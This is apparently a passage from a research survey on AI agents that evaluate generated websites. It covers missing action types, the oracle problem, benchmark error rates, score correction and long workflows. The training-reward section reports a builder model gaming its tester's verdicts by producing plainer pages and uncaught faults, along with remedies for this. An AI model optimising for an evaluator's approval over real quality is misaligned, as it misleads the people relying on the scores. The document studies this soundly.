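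A tester needs two sessions with separate logins to catch this, plus a command for switching between them. Switching is enough to test the ten-minute hold. If the fault occurs only when both users confirm within the same fraction of a second, the tester must send the two clicks in parallel, which an agent that takes one action per step cannot do.

### Reading the code

The first premise does not hold for a tester that can read the source code as well as use the page. The code of the two calendars differs, so a careful reader could tell them apart without dragging anything. The argument therefore applies only to testers that base their verdicts on interaction. In practice, code has been a weak source of evidence, since FronTalk's code reader did worse than its agent.

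Wang and colleagues report a much larger gap. They scored more than 70 pages by hand, without knowing which model had made each one, and measured how well automatic scores correlated with theirs, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.065 when it read only the code, and 0.309 when it also had screenshots and a list of criteria for each task. WebCatalyst's interactive tester reached 0.812 with GPT-5.6 Terra as its model.

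That comparison favours the interactive tester, because the human scorers used a simplified version of the tester's criteria. It also addressed a different question, how good a game is to play, which is hard to tell from the code, whereas a single broken drag handler may be easy to spot there.

WebCatalyst gives its agent the source code too, but only as a guide to which keys and clicks the page supports. The judge that scores each step receives screenshots and a record of the action but not the code, so the code doesn't count as evidence. The agent gets at most 12,000 characters of code, which is about a third of a typical page, since pages from WebCatalyst's builder model averaged 33 to 39 kilobytes. If WebCatalyst keeps the start of the file, it will often cut the scripts, which usually come last.

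### Adding a drag command

Another reply is to extend the action set. Adding "mouse down", "move" and "mouse up" would be enough for both a drag and the signature. This solves the problem for the two calendars, because they would no longer respond identically to every permitted sequence.

Designers can offer the drag as three separate commands or as one. With three, the agent gets a screenshot in the middle of the drag and can check that the selection grows as the mouse moves, but the drag takes at least three of WebCatalyst's eight steps. A single command, such as "drag from here to there", takes one step, but the agent sees nothing in between. The mouse may also jump straight from 10:00 to 11:00, unlike one moved by hand, and a calendar that marks each box as the pointer crosses it may then skip the 10:30 box. WebCatalyst's command for moving the mouse can address this by dividing a movement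 into smaller ones.

A larger action set can also lead an agent to choose worse actions. Shen and colleagues limited their agent to six actions (click, type, scroll, go back, search and stop) because complex action sets "can hinder performance", a claim they took from earlier work and did not test themselves. With WebCatalyst's larger action set, the prompt has to explain when a click needs coordinates and when coordinates would spin the player's view, how a delay before an action differs from the length of a hold, and why a key combination may not include a mouse button. If the agent writes an invalid command, the software returns the error and lets it try again, with up to three attempts.

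An agent that has a drag command may still use it poorly. Pham-Dinh and colleagues built MiniWeb, a set of 65 linked websites with 369 tasks, and graded each basic skill in a task separately. Dragging and gestures were the weakest skill group for all ten agents they tested. The average success rate was 12.4%, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest group, and no agent exceeded 24%. The percentages suggest that there were only 17 drag exercises, of which the best agents completed four, so the sample is too small to rank the agents reliably. The overall weakness is clearer because the ten agents together succeeded in only about 21 of 170 attempts.

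An evaluating agent that drags this unreliably would mark most working calendars as failing. Adding a drag command would have replaced a test the agent could not perform with one it usually performs badly. The resulting false fails are harder to notice than those caused by a missing command, because the record shows an attempted drag.

All ten agents were open models with nine billion parameters or fewer, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models. They may also partly reflect a lack of practice. Pham-Dinh and colleagues had a model label 15,700 tasks from four older web-task collections, and only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging, while none involved drawing. Agents trained specifically for web and computer use averaged about 9% on drags, half the figure for general models, although they were better at typing.

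Pham-Dinh and colleagues generated 3,128 short examples of single skills, at about four cents each, and trained a four-billion-parameter model on them. Its success on single-skill tasks rose by 24.9 points across 13 websites not used in training, with gains in every skill group. The software around the model stayed the same, so for this model at least, part of the weakness was a lack of skill rather than a missing command. A richer action set therefore looks more promising, provided that the tester is also trained to use it.

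### Scripts that do what no visitor could

An agent that can run its own scripts seems to escape the fixed action set. It can drag, hold keys, draw and open a second session. But it can also do things no visitor can, which creates a new kind of false pass.

If a faded welcome message leaves a transparent layer over the booking site's calendar, a visitor who tries to drag presses on the layer, and nothing happens. A script can send a "mouse down" event straight to the 10:00 box underneath, followed by the other events of a drag. The calendar's code works, so it selects the hour and the test passes, even though nobody can book a room on the site. A script could skip even more by calling the function that selects a slot, or by sending a finished booking to the server.

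Smaller shortcuts have the same effect. Playwright's usual command for filling in a text field inserts all the text at once instead of pressing individual keys. If a search box should react to each keystroke, a test that uses this command may miss a fault, or report one that a person typing would never encounter.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues restrict their script writer to prevent this. It may read the whole DOM, but it can act only through mouse and keyboard events on visible elements. To succeed, a script must also pass a check on the site's data or on the requests sent to the server. The check must fail before the script runs and pass afterwards, so a script that does nothing cannot succeed. Pham-Dinh and colleagues could write such checks because they had built the sites and knew which request each control sends. Someone testing a newly generated site doesn't know this in advance.

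WebCatalyst takes a complementary precaution by recording which element received each click. On the booking site, that record would show that the click landed on the transparent layer instead of the calendar box the agent expected. An evaluating agent that writes scripts could combine the two precautions. Its scripts could use any sequence of real mouse and keyboard input, but they could not call the page's functions, and they would record which element received each press. The agent could then reach every behaviour in the second table with input that one or two visitors could also produce.

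### Typed actions

Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that websites should offer agents larger units to use instead of clicks. These *typed actions*, which they call "web verbs", are functions with named inputs of a specified kind, a structured result and a documented purpose. In their example, a Google Maps verb takes a starting point and a destination and returns the travel time, distance and route. Behind it, a Playwright script fills in two boxes, clicks "Driving" and reads the result from the page. Another verb might call the company's server directly, and the agent would not see the difference.

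Jiang and colleagues argue for verbs because long chains of clicks are fragile. They cite an agent that completed 61.7% of WebArena tasks overall but only 35.4% of those that spanned several sites. In one of their own cases, a user wants hotels in Anchorage ranked by their total distance from a set of museums. The agent with verbs wrote a short program that looked up each distance and added them up, while the browser agent never calculated the totals. Jiang and colleagues wrote verbs for more than ten websites and report that all of their more than one hundred test tasks succeeded. Since they chose both the verbs and the tasks, this shows that the approach can work where suitable verbs exist, but not how agents would do on sites without prepared verbs.

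Jiang and colleagues want agents to complete tasks on existing sites, so bypassing an awkward calendar is useful to them, but a tester needs to check the calendar itself. A verb such as "reserve(room, start, end)" that calls the server would create a booking whether the calendar worked or not. The tester again could not tell the working page from the broken one, this time because the action bypasses the calendar.

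A verb that performs the drag in the browser would avoid this. But Jiang and colleagues also suggest that a good verb should handle pop-ups and retry after failures, both of which a tester would want to know about. If the calendar responds only to every second drag, a verb that retries automatically will hide the fault. Someone also has to write the verb for a site that has just been built. If the builder model writes it, the tester depends on code from the model it is testing.

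The proposal allows verbs to have conditions that must hold before and after they run, and this part would carry over well. A drag command with the condition "afterwards, exactly the boxes from 10:00 to 11:00 are selected" would give the tester a precise expected result, and would have caught the false pass on the half-hour calendar.

### Checks written for each site

*LiveEvalBench*, by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026, a different team from WebCatalyst's), varies the checks from site to site. It has 100 requests for web projects and divides the evaluation, scored out of 90, among three agents. One builds and launches the project (up to 15 points), one inspects the code (up to 30), and one, the UI Tester, uses the finished site through a browser without seeing the code (up to 45).

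The criteria are the same for every builder model that answers a given request. Some are general, such as the quality of interaction, and others come from the request itself. The UI Tester adapts its checks to each site. It uses the DOM and the accessibility tree to find the elements to which a criterion applies, then writes a concrete check for each. If one model built the room menu as a dropdown and another as a row of buttons, the tester writes a check to suit each version.

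This removes one source of false fails, since a site no longer fails for having an unexpected layout. The tester chooses better among the sequences it can already perform, but it gains no new actions, so it still can't distinguish two calendars that respond identically to all of those sequences. Writing checks from the DOM may even steer the tester away from the problem, because it can find several checks to write for a "Confirm" button but none for the grid of unmarked boxes next to it. The criteria taken from the request guard against this, because "users can select a time range by dragging" stays on the list whatever the DOM looks like.

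If one concrete check fails, the site loses all the points for that criterion, so a gap in the action set can greatly lower its score. Interaction is worth 22.5 points, so a working site might lose a quarter of the total score because the tester could not perform one drag, or performed it badly. This is a real possibility because 18 of the benchmark's 100 requests are for games and 14 are for 3D designs.

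The UI Tester agreed with the majority of three human raters on 85.7% of judgements across 70 projects. Agreement was lowest for interaction (83.0%) and highest for visual quality (88.7%). Agreement on interaction may be lower because the tester could not perform some interactions, but interaction is also harder to judge in general, and these figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

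Wang, Wen and colleagues define an evaluator as a persona, a set of criteria and a list of tools, which may be the most useful idea for this problem. To imitate a visitor on a phone, they keep the usual criteria, take away the keyboard and allow only touch. This makes the action set an explicit setting that researchers can change, although a new kind of action still needs new code.

### Varying only the action set

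None of these studies changes an evaluator's action set while keeping everything else the same. Wu and colleagues removed FronTalk's image tools, which do not act on the page. Wang and colleagues added WebCatalyst's whole interactive tester to the training. Wang, Wen and colleagues merged their three evaluators into one, and Shen and colleagues varied the number of steps. The ten agents on MiniWeb differed in models and training as well as software. There is good reason to believe that missing actions cause wrong verdicts, but there is no measurement of how many.

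The experiment would not be difficult to set up. It needs pairs of pages that are identical except for one fault. In some pairs, the fault would be in a feature that requires a drag, a held key or a second user, and in the others, it would be in a feature that an ordinary click can reach. The same model would test every page twice, with the same prompt and step limit, once with a small action set and once with a larger one. In the first group, the false-pass and false-fail rates should add up to about 1 with the small set, and any fall below that with the larger set would measure how much the extra actions help. If the sum rises in the second group, the larger set has made the agent worse at choosing actions. Comparing the two changes would show whether the benefit of the larger set outweighs the harm.

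## How a verdict is reached and how often it is wrong

An agent that can perform every necessary action may still give a wrong verdict, because it also has to decide what to test and judge the result. On the booking site, it might never think to try an overlapping booking. It might think of the test but choose two times that don't overlap, such as 10:00 to 11:00 and 11:00 to 12:00. Or it might run the test correctly, see the second booking appear in the calendar, and conclude that booking works. Each of these mistakes produces the same false pass, so the verdict alone doesn't show where the agent went wrong.

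### A rule that nobody wrote down

Suppose a customer asks only for a page where staff can book meeting rooms. A site that accepts two overlapping bookings for the same room still meets the request as written, and the page shows no error. A tester can recognise the fault only by inferring from the purpose of a meeting room that two groups can't use it at once. Software testers call this difficulty of knowing the correct result the *oracle problem*.

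The overlap rule is easy because almost everyone would agree on it. It is less clear whether a user should be able to book a slot that has already begun, or cancel a colleague's booking. An agent that misjudges what the customer wants will give a wrong verdict even if it operates the page perfectly.

People have the same difficulty. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare pairs of web pages that two models had built for the same request. Without written criteria, two experts agreed on 65% of 100 pairs. With a list of yes-or-no criteria for each request, agreement was 92% on a set of 50 pairs. Experts who agree can still both be wrong. If the criteria leave out the overlap rule, two experts can easily agree that a broken booking site is fine.

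### One hundred sites with known faults

WebTestBench, which Kong and colleagues published in March 2026, covers all three tasks. They collected 451 ideas for web applications from developer communities and blogs, selected 100, and had the AI website builder Lovable write the applications. Annotators then wrote a checklist for each application, tried every item by hand and recorded whether it passed. If an application had fewer than three defects, they asked Lovable for more features or changed the instruction until it had at least three. The checklists have 1,750 items, of which 448 fail. Constraints such as the overlap rule account for 398 items.

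The agent under evaluation gets the original instruction and the site, but not the checklist. It first writes up to 20 test cases of its own, then carries them out in a browser and gives each one a pass or a fail. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, matches the agent's test cases to the annotators' items. Kong and colleagues then calculate four figures:

- *coverage*, the share of the annotators' items that the agent's test cases match
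- *precision*, the share of the agent's reported defects that are real
- *recall*, the share of the real defects that the agent reports
- *F1*, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is low if either is low

An item that the agent never tested counts as a pass. Suppose the booking site has a checklist of ten items, three of which fail. The agent writes test cases for seven of the ten. It finds one real defect, wrongly passes another and has no test case for the third. It also reports two working features as broken. Its coverage is 70%, and its precision, recall and F1 are all one third.

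That would have been an unusually good result on WebTestBench. None of the ten models reached 70% coverage, and the best F1 was 26.4%. Kong and colleagues also gave four of the models the annotators' checklist, so that they only had to carry out the tests and judge the results:

| Model | Coverage, own test cases | Precision, own → human checklist | Recall, own → human checklist | F1, own → human checklist |
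|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63.1% | 25.8% → 47.0% | 33.3% → 63.4% | 26.4% → 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7% | 32.1% → 61.0% | 19.7% → 47.4% | 21.9% → 49.2% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 63.5% | 34.8% → 44.3% | 24.6% → 30.4% | 25.1% → 31.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 66.0% | 34.6% → 53.4% | 20.8% → 38.7% | 23.4% → 40.9% |

These scores look even worse next to a trivial tester that marks every item on the human checklist as broken, which would have 100% recall, 25.6% precision (448 out of 1,750) and an F1 of about 41%. GPT-5.1's precision with its own test cases was almost the same as this base rate, so its defect reports were hardly more informative than items picked at random. The comparison is rough because Kong and colleagues seem to have averaged the scores over applications. (GPT-5.1's published F1 differs from the 29.1% that its published precision and recall would give.) F1 is also a poor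 guide to usefulness, since nobody would want a tester that reports everything as broken. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 61.0% precision with the human checklist is therefore a real achievement, even though its F1 is only eight points above the trivial tester's.

The results for constraints fit the oracle problem well. The models' own test cases covered 76% to 83% of the items about functions but only 40% to 54% of the constraints. With the human checklist, however, every model had its highest F1 on constraints, reaching 66.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Once someone has written down that a second booking must fail, checking it is fairly easy, because the site either accepts the booking or refuses it. The prompt even gave double-booked meeting rooms as an example of a constraint, so the models would not have had to come up with that rule themselves for a booking site.

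Missing test cases explain only part of the low recall. If defects were spread evenly over the items, GPT-5.1's recall with its own test cases should be about 40% (63.1% of 63.4%), but it was 33.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 30%, but the actual recall was 19.7%. The models' test cases may have missed the faulty items more often than the working ones, or may have been too vague to expose the faults. Kong and colleagues report that for items about a site's content, models often failed to write test cases aimed at the actual defects.

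Coverage also depends on how many test cases a model writes. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), which describes a system that builds, tests and repairs websites, reports that generated tests covered 88.9% of the reference cases in WebGen-Bench. But the system wrote 23.5 test cases per site, compared with an average of 6.4 reference cases. In a sample from WebTestBench, models wrote about 19 per application, compared with 17.6 in the human checklists. Those checklists also include rules the instructions don't mention, so the two coverage figures are a poor basis for judging which system chooses tests better.

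### Passing a feature without evidence

Kong and colleagues found that models tended to pass an item when they saw no explicit evidence either way, a tendency the researchers call "default-correctness bias". An agent that tests cancellation on the booking site may click "Cancel", see no error message and answer PASS. The requirement is that cancelling frees the room, but the agent hasn't checked whether anyone can book the slot again.

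The same agents also gave many false fails, some because a page had not finished updating. The prompt contributed too, because it required the agent to mark an item as FAIL if it could not carry out the test. It also required the agent to rely on the DOM and not use screenshots, which makes it hard to judge, for example, whether the pictures on a site suit its subject. Content items had the lowest F1 of the four kinds, with or without the human checklist.

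One remedy is to require evidence for every verdict. In *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), one agent explores a site for up to 100 steps without seeing the acceptance criteria. A second agent then searches the recorded pages and actions to decide whether the site meets each criterion, and it must cite a particular step, screenshot or stored page for every decision. In the cancellation example, it would have to cite a step in which the calendar showed the slot as free.

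This makes verdicts easier to check, but an agent that explores without the criteria may never test what they cover. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by measuring which lines of the site's code have run. If three interactions in a row reach no new code, another model reads the unused code and suggests what to try next. On a booking site with an overlap check, it could suggest booking the same slot twice. The method helps least when a rule is missing altogether, because if the builder model left out the overlap check, there is no unused code on which to base that suggestion.

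WebCraftBench's overall scores agreed with people's preferences between two sites in 85.3% of 197 comparisons. This agreement rate supports using the benchmark to rank sites, but it doesn't measure how often a verdict on a single criterion is right, because errors on individual criteria can cancel out in the total.

### Newer sites with subtler bugs

The commercial models in WebTestBench date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But the sites under test have also improved. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (September 2026) presents CATTest, a set of 102 applications that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from long and demanding instructions. The testing agent gets a description of each application but no checklist. It writes browser scripts to explore the application and returns a list of bugs. No model reached 43 on the benchmark's R-score,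 which compares that list with the confirmed bugs.

It was hard to establish which bugs existed, because agents found a substantial number that people had missed when testing the applications by hand. The researchers therefore pooled reports from people and several models, had people reproduce each bug, and repeated the process until all new reports were duplicates or false alarms. They also clarified ambiguous requirements and changed the code to remove borderline faults, such as an element a few pixels out of place. Kong and colleagues had annotators check one another's work but did not pool reports in this way, so some of the "false alarms" in WebTestBench may be real defects that the annotators missed. If so, the agents' true precision is somewhat higher than reported.

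*From Runnable to Shippable* reports a more favourable result. Its testing agent caught every real defect in a set of applications prepared for the purpose, and all its errors were false alarms. In three cases, its script timed out waiting for an element that did not exist. The paper calls such errors safe because they only trigger an unnecessary repair, but a builder model may break a working feature by rewriting it.

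### Working features that fail the test

Some false fails come from reading a requirement too literally. In an example from Li and colleagues, a scoring page was supposed to have a row of stars for rating a "Demonstration", but the row was labelled "Presentation". The instructions explicitly allowed equivalent features with different wording. People accepted the row, while both a language model and an agent rejected it. An agent that makes this mistake could fail the booking site because its button reads "Reserve" instead of "Confirm". Telling the agent to be lenient would also be risky, because a small difference in wording sometimes matters, as between "available rooms" and "booked rooms".

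To study single verdicts, Li and colleagues assembled 502 test cases, each with a web page, a task and a label for whether the page allows the task. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent trained to operate screens, tried the tasks, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 only read the code. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 56% of the tasks were possible, and that the testers had roughly these error rates:

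| Tester | Working features it passed | Broken features it failed | Share of all features it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 70% | 81% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 90% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading the code | 94% | 49% | 75% |

The agent sometimes failed to complete a task and attributed its own failure to the page. The code readers often found code that looked relevant and assumed that it worked. UI-TARS-1.5 and GPT-4.1 were each right in 75.1% of cases, but the verdicts of one would put the share of working features at 47% and those of the other at 69%.

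Li and colleagues also tested a pipeline in which one model plans the tests, UI-TARS-1.5 carries them out and a model summarizes the results. When the pipeline graded each page separately, its preferences matched the experts' in 60.6% of pairs. GPT-4.1 reached 60.9% from the code and one screenshot, and 70.3% when it was shown both pages side by side. People reached 84.6%. Li and colleagues attribute the pipeline's weak result to errors that accumulate from stage to stage. Plans were sometimes too general to distinguish two pages, or so specific that a small difference in design caused a failure. These models are from 2025, and a better model for carrying out the tests might change the comparison.

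### Expected results written as code

Language models can also give different answers about the same page. In *WebTestPilot*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed five models a screenshot of a shopping cart ten times each and asked whether the cart contained only one item. The models gave seven distinct answers.

The WebTestPilot system writes the expected result as a short program. It first splits a requirement into steps, each with a condition, an action and an expectation. For the expectation "the product is now in the cart", it defines what a product and a cart consist of, such as a title, a price and a quantity. It reads those values from the product page and from the cart before and after the action. The program then checks that the cart contains everything it held before plus the new product, and that the subtotal has risen by the right amount. This also catches faults that the requirement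 doesn't mention, such as a new product replacing an old one.

On the booking site, the overlap rule would be a condition on every pair of bookings a and b for the same room:

a.end ≤ b.start or b.end ≤ a.start

A booking from 10:00 to 11:00 and another from 10:30 to 11:30 violate the condition that bookings must not overlap, since each ends after the other starts. Given the right times, a program that checks this condition will always return the same correct answer. But a language model still has to think of the condition and read the times from the page. Someone also has to attempt the second booking, because a calendar with no overlapping bookings satisfies the condition even if the site would have accepted an overlapping booking.

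Teoh and colleagues tested WebTestPilot on four established open-source web applications, with 100 requirements and one planted bug for each. Its precision and recall were both 96%, compared with 26% and 69% for PinATA, an earlier testing agent. WebTestPilot also found 22 of 23 real bugs reproduced from the projects' bug reports, while PinATA found 15.

The comparison between WebTestPilot and PinATA doesn't show how much WebTestPilot's formal checks contribute. PinATA completed only 8% of the tests as intended, compared with 99% for WebTestPilot, so many of PinATA's false alarms may have come from navigation errors. No experiment removes the checks while keeping WebTestPilot's navigation.

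WebTestPilot's scores are much higher than those on WebTestBench, although it used GPT-4.1, which is older than any of the commercial models tested there. The difference probably comes from the task. Teoh and colleagues assume that the requirements list every condition, action and expected outcome in order. Each planted bug also lies on the path that its requirement describes. A customer who orders a booking page in two sentences doesn't provide that level of detail. When Teoh and colleagues deleted 10% of the sentences from a requirement, the share of tests completed fell from 100% to 70% with GPT-4.1. Rewriting the requirements in another style had the same effect, so wording matters as well as completeness.

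### Running the same test twenty times

Another way to deal with changing answers is to measure how much they change. Salva and Taguelmimt (2025), in *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, ran tests written in ordinary language 20 times each with eight open models. They call a test *unsound* if it can reject a site that meets its specification (a false fail). They argue that every test of this kind is unsound, because the wording may be ambiguous and the agent may make mistakes.

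One test step was to check that the term "Course" is "present 4 times". Some models took this to mean exactly four times, others took it to mean at least four, and some switched between the two readings from run to run. Both readings are reasonable, so a better model can't fully solve the problem, and the person who writes the test has to specify which one applies.

Salva and Taguelmimt reduce false fails by adding a third verdict, "inconclusive". Before each action, their software checks that the page has the elements the action needs. Afterwards, it checks that the agent carried out the action and that the page visibly changed. If any of these checks fails, the test stops and is marked inconclusive. The test fails only if a statement about the final page is false.

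An inconclusive verdict keeps a working site from failing because of an agent's mistake, but it also keeps some broken sites from failing. If the booking site has no "Cancel" button, or has one that does nothing, the test ends as inconclusive, whereas Kong and colleagues' prompt would require a FAIL. Neither rule is always right, because a missing button and an agent that looked in the wrong place can produce the same record. A person should therefore review the inconclusive results, and a benchmark should count them in its score.

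Only the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, exceeded 93.3% accuracy on all three kinds of step (checking that the page is ready, performing an action and judging a statement). Salva and Taguelmimt took that threshold from industrial quality control. The other models had between 3 and 24 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

Repeating a test measures how consistent a model is, but a model can be consistently wrong. If a model performs a step correctly with probability p, its results have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.14 whether the model is right 98% of the time or 2% of the time. Qwen 3 14B behaved predictably in many tests, including some that it nearly always got wrong. Taking a majority vote over 20 runs would make such errors even more likely.

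### What wrong verdicts do to a score

Let p be the true share of features that work, s the chance that the tester passes a working feature, and c the chance that it fails a broken one. The share of features that pass the test, q, consists of working features that it rightly passes and broken ones that it wrongly passes:

q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of working features (s = 0.9) and fails 70% of broken ones (c = 0.7). A site where 60% of features work then scores 0.54 + 0.12 = 66%, and a site where 80% work scores 0.72 + 0.06 = 78%. The errors raise the weaker site's score by six points and lower the stronger site's by two, which shrinks the measured gap from 20 points to 12.

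Rearranging the formula shows why:

q = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)p

Even a site where nothing works scores 1 − c, which is 30% in this example. Each additional point of true quality adds only s + c − 1, or 0.6 points. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

For a score of 66%, the correction gives (0.66 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.60, as it should. To use it, researchers need people to check a sample of verdicts that includes working features, to estimate s, and broken ones, to estimate c. An overall agreement figure, such as the 80.2% for FronTalk's agent, is not enough, because the same accuracy can come with very different values of s and c, as it did for UI-TARS-1.5 and GPT-4.1 on Li and colleagues' test cases.

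The compression can be severe. Kong and colleagues' figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the human checklist imply an s of about 0.90 and a c of about 0.47. With such a tester, a gap of 20 points between two builder models would shrink to about seven. (This is approximate because the published figures are averages over applications.)

The correction fails when s + c = 1, because the tester then passes broken features as often as working ones and the formula divides by zero. This happens with the two calendars that look identical to an agent without a drag command. If s + c is only slightly above 1, small errors in the score become large errors in the estimate. Even in the example, where the divisor is 0.6, an uncertainty of three points in q becomes five points in p. The estimate of c may also be poor if few features are broken. If 20 of 200 sampled features are broken, a measured c of 0.7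 has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

It can also mislead when s and c differ between builder models. Stronger builders may leave subtler bugs, which the tester catches less often. Suppose builder A gets 80% of its features right and leaves obvious bugs, so c is 0.7. Builder B gets 75% right, but its bugs are subtle and c is 0.4. With s = 0.9 for both, A scores 78% and B scores 82.5%, so the worse builder ranks first. If researchers measure c on A's sites and apply it to both, the corrected figures are 80% for A and 87.5% for B, which widens B's false lead from 4.5 to 7.5 points. To avoid this, they would need to check a separate sample for each builder, which removes much of the saving from automatic testing.

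### Verdicts as a training reward

Training a builder model on a tester's verdicts can also change c. The training rewards every page the tester passes, including pages with faults it missed. The builder model will then tend to produce more of those faults, and its score can rise without the sites improving as much.

Wang and colleagues trained a builder model by having it write five pages for each request. WebCatalyst's agent tried each page, a judging model gave it a score R from 0 to 100, and the training made pages with above-average scores more likely. This led the builder model to write plainer games.

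Their remedy, the *Visual Anchor*, compares each page with a reference. Before the training, GPT-5.5 writes a page for every request, and the agent operates it to collect screenshots. During the training, a model compares the highest-scoring screenshot of the new page with the highest-scoring one of the reference page. It sets a penalty D between 0 and 100, which is zero if the new page looks as good or better. The reward is

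r = (R − D) / 100

If a plain page scores 80 and a richer one 72, the training favours the plain page on those scores alone. With a penalty of 25 for the plain page and none for the richer one, the rewards become 0.55 and 0.72, and the training favours the richer page. Since the training compares the five pages with one another, an equal penalty for all of them has no effect. The Visual Anchor can therefore help only if at least one page looks better than the others.

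Wang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time:

| Training | WebGen-Bench accuracy | Games: appearance | Games: functionality | Games: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 81.5 | 56.1 | 68.8 |
| Agent-based score only | 52.2 | 71.3 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| With penalty, references from the untrained model | 55.5 | 82.7 | 57.3 | 70.0 |
| With penalty, references from GPT-5.5 | 56.8 | 82.3 | 58.2 | 70.3 |
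| With GPT-5.5 references and Action-Trace Credit | 56.9 | 87.5 | 63.2 | 75.3 |

The penalty restored the games' appearance but removed about half of the gain in functionality. Some of that gain may have come from making the games simpler. At first, references from the untrained model worked almost as well as those from GPT-5.5. Later in training, several scores fell with the untrained model's references but stayed fairly stable with those from GPT-5.5.

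*Action-Trace Credit* raised both game scores by about five points. It records which functions in the page's code ran during each successful action, and gives that code more of the credit if the page scored above average. Wang and colleagues don't assign blame for failed actions in the same way, because the cause may be missing code, which leaves no trace. The method depends on a model to decide which actions succeeded, so a false pass could reinforce faulty code.

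Appearance scores on the games fell by ten points while several WebGen-Bench scores rose steadily, so a team that looked only at WebGen-Bench would have seen an improvement. The Visual Anchor addresses the loss in appearance, but it compares only screenshots, so it does nothing about broken behaviour that the agent overlooks.

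## Long workflows and steps that are never tested

The error rates in the previous section were for single verdicts, mostly on short tests. The test of the booking site's overlap rule is longer. It takes about 18 actions, including a login, a drag, three form fields and a confirmation for each of two users.

### What a horizon is

A test's horizon is the number of dependent steps in it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, that the horizon is a property of the task and not of the agent. An inefficient agent might take 40 actions on the overlap test, but the test's horizon is still 18. The horizon does depend on the site, however. If one builder model puts the booking form on a single screen and another spreads it over four, the same test case has a longer horizon on the second site.

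*LongWebBench* measures the length of a page separately from the number of actions a task requires. It counts a page as long if it is taller than three screens, and about 31% of the 490 pages in its appearance tests are taller than ten. Of its 507 interaction tasks, 27% need one to three actions, 52% need four to six, and 21% need seven or more. A long page doesn't always need a long test. The booking site fits on one screen but needs 18 actions, whereas a page of thirty screens may need only one click.

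The number of test cases is also different from the length of a workflow. A mistake in one of fifty separate one-step tests doesn't affect the other 49 verdicts, but the same mistake in a chain of fifty dependent steps can ruin everything after it.

### Fifty steps at 98%

Suppose the tester performs each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through t steps without an error is pᵗ. With p = 0.98 and t = 50, this is about 36%, so the tester would make at least one mistake in about 64% of runs, even on a flawless site.

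Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model completes with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A tester with 98% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 34 steps without an error. At 99% accuracy, the same chance covers about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it covers about 693. Small improvements in accuracy therefore matter a great deal for long tests. To finish a 50-step test without an error 90% of the time, a tester needs about 99.8% accuracy per step.

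Results on working websites suggest that 98% is a reasonable starting figure. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks on ten websites that the researchers had built and checked, so the agents themselves caused nearly all the failures. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 85.3% of the tasks in an average of 14.3 actions. Under the simple model, that corresponds to 98.9% accuracy per action, which would give a 57% chance of completing a 50-step test. Fara-7B, a small agent, completed 35.7% in an average of 18.9 actions, which corresponds to 94.7% accuracy per action and about a 7% chance of completing 50 steps. These conversions are rough, since the tasks vary in length and the agents recovered from some of their mistakes.

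### Agents that correct themselves

Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects an error. They present both assumptions as simplifications, and neither holds for web agents.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs. Agents recovered on their own from 54.8% of their errors in OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop and browser applications, and from 32.8% in web tasks. Recovery often took only a few steps. The web figure may be too low, because the web records had no screenshots and the annotators counted a recovery only if they could find evidence of it. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports that two agents returned to a human's path after a similar share of their deviations, 36% and 31%.

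If an agent recovers from a share r of its errors, the chance of completing the test becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ᵗ

For a 50-step task at 98% accuracy per step, the web recovery rate raises the chance of success from 36% to 51%, and the OSWorld rate raises it to 64%. These figures assume that recovery takes no extra steps, but every detour uses up part of an agent's step limit. *BEAP-Agent* (2026), which has a built-in method for going back to an earlier state, reached a valid state in 65.5% of its attempts, with an average of 2.72 steps per attempt.

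Recovering from a mistake is harder when the site is under test. A tester that books the wrong slot has to cancel the booking, and it may not have checked yet whether cancelling works.

An agent also has to notice an error before it can correct it. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found the first uncorrected mistake in each. They then had agents take over at various points up to 25 steps later, without telling them anything was wrong. The agents noticed at most 44.0% of the inherited errors. Even with three attempts, they completed at most 25.5% of the tasks. These rates are lower than Duan and colleagues' partly because Hu and colleagues used only failed runs, which excludes mistakes that agents quickly fix. In their sample, 78.1% of errors became visible three or more steps after the mistake,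 with a median delay of 17 steps.

Some errors never become visible. Suppose the tester makes the first booking for Tuesday at ten and, by mistake, the second for Wednesday at ten. The site correctly accepts both, but the tester expected a refusal, so it reports that the site allows double bookings. No error message appears during the run, and the only sign of the mistake is a date that the tester has already misread.

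### Errors that come in clusters

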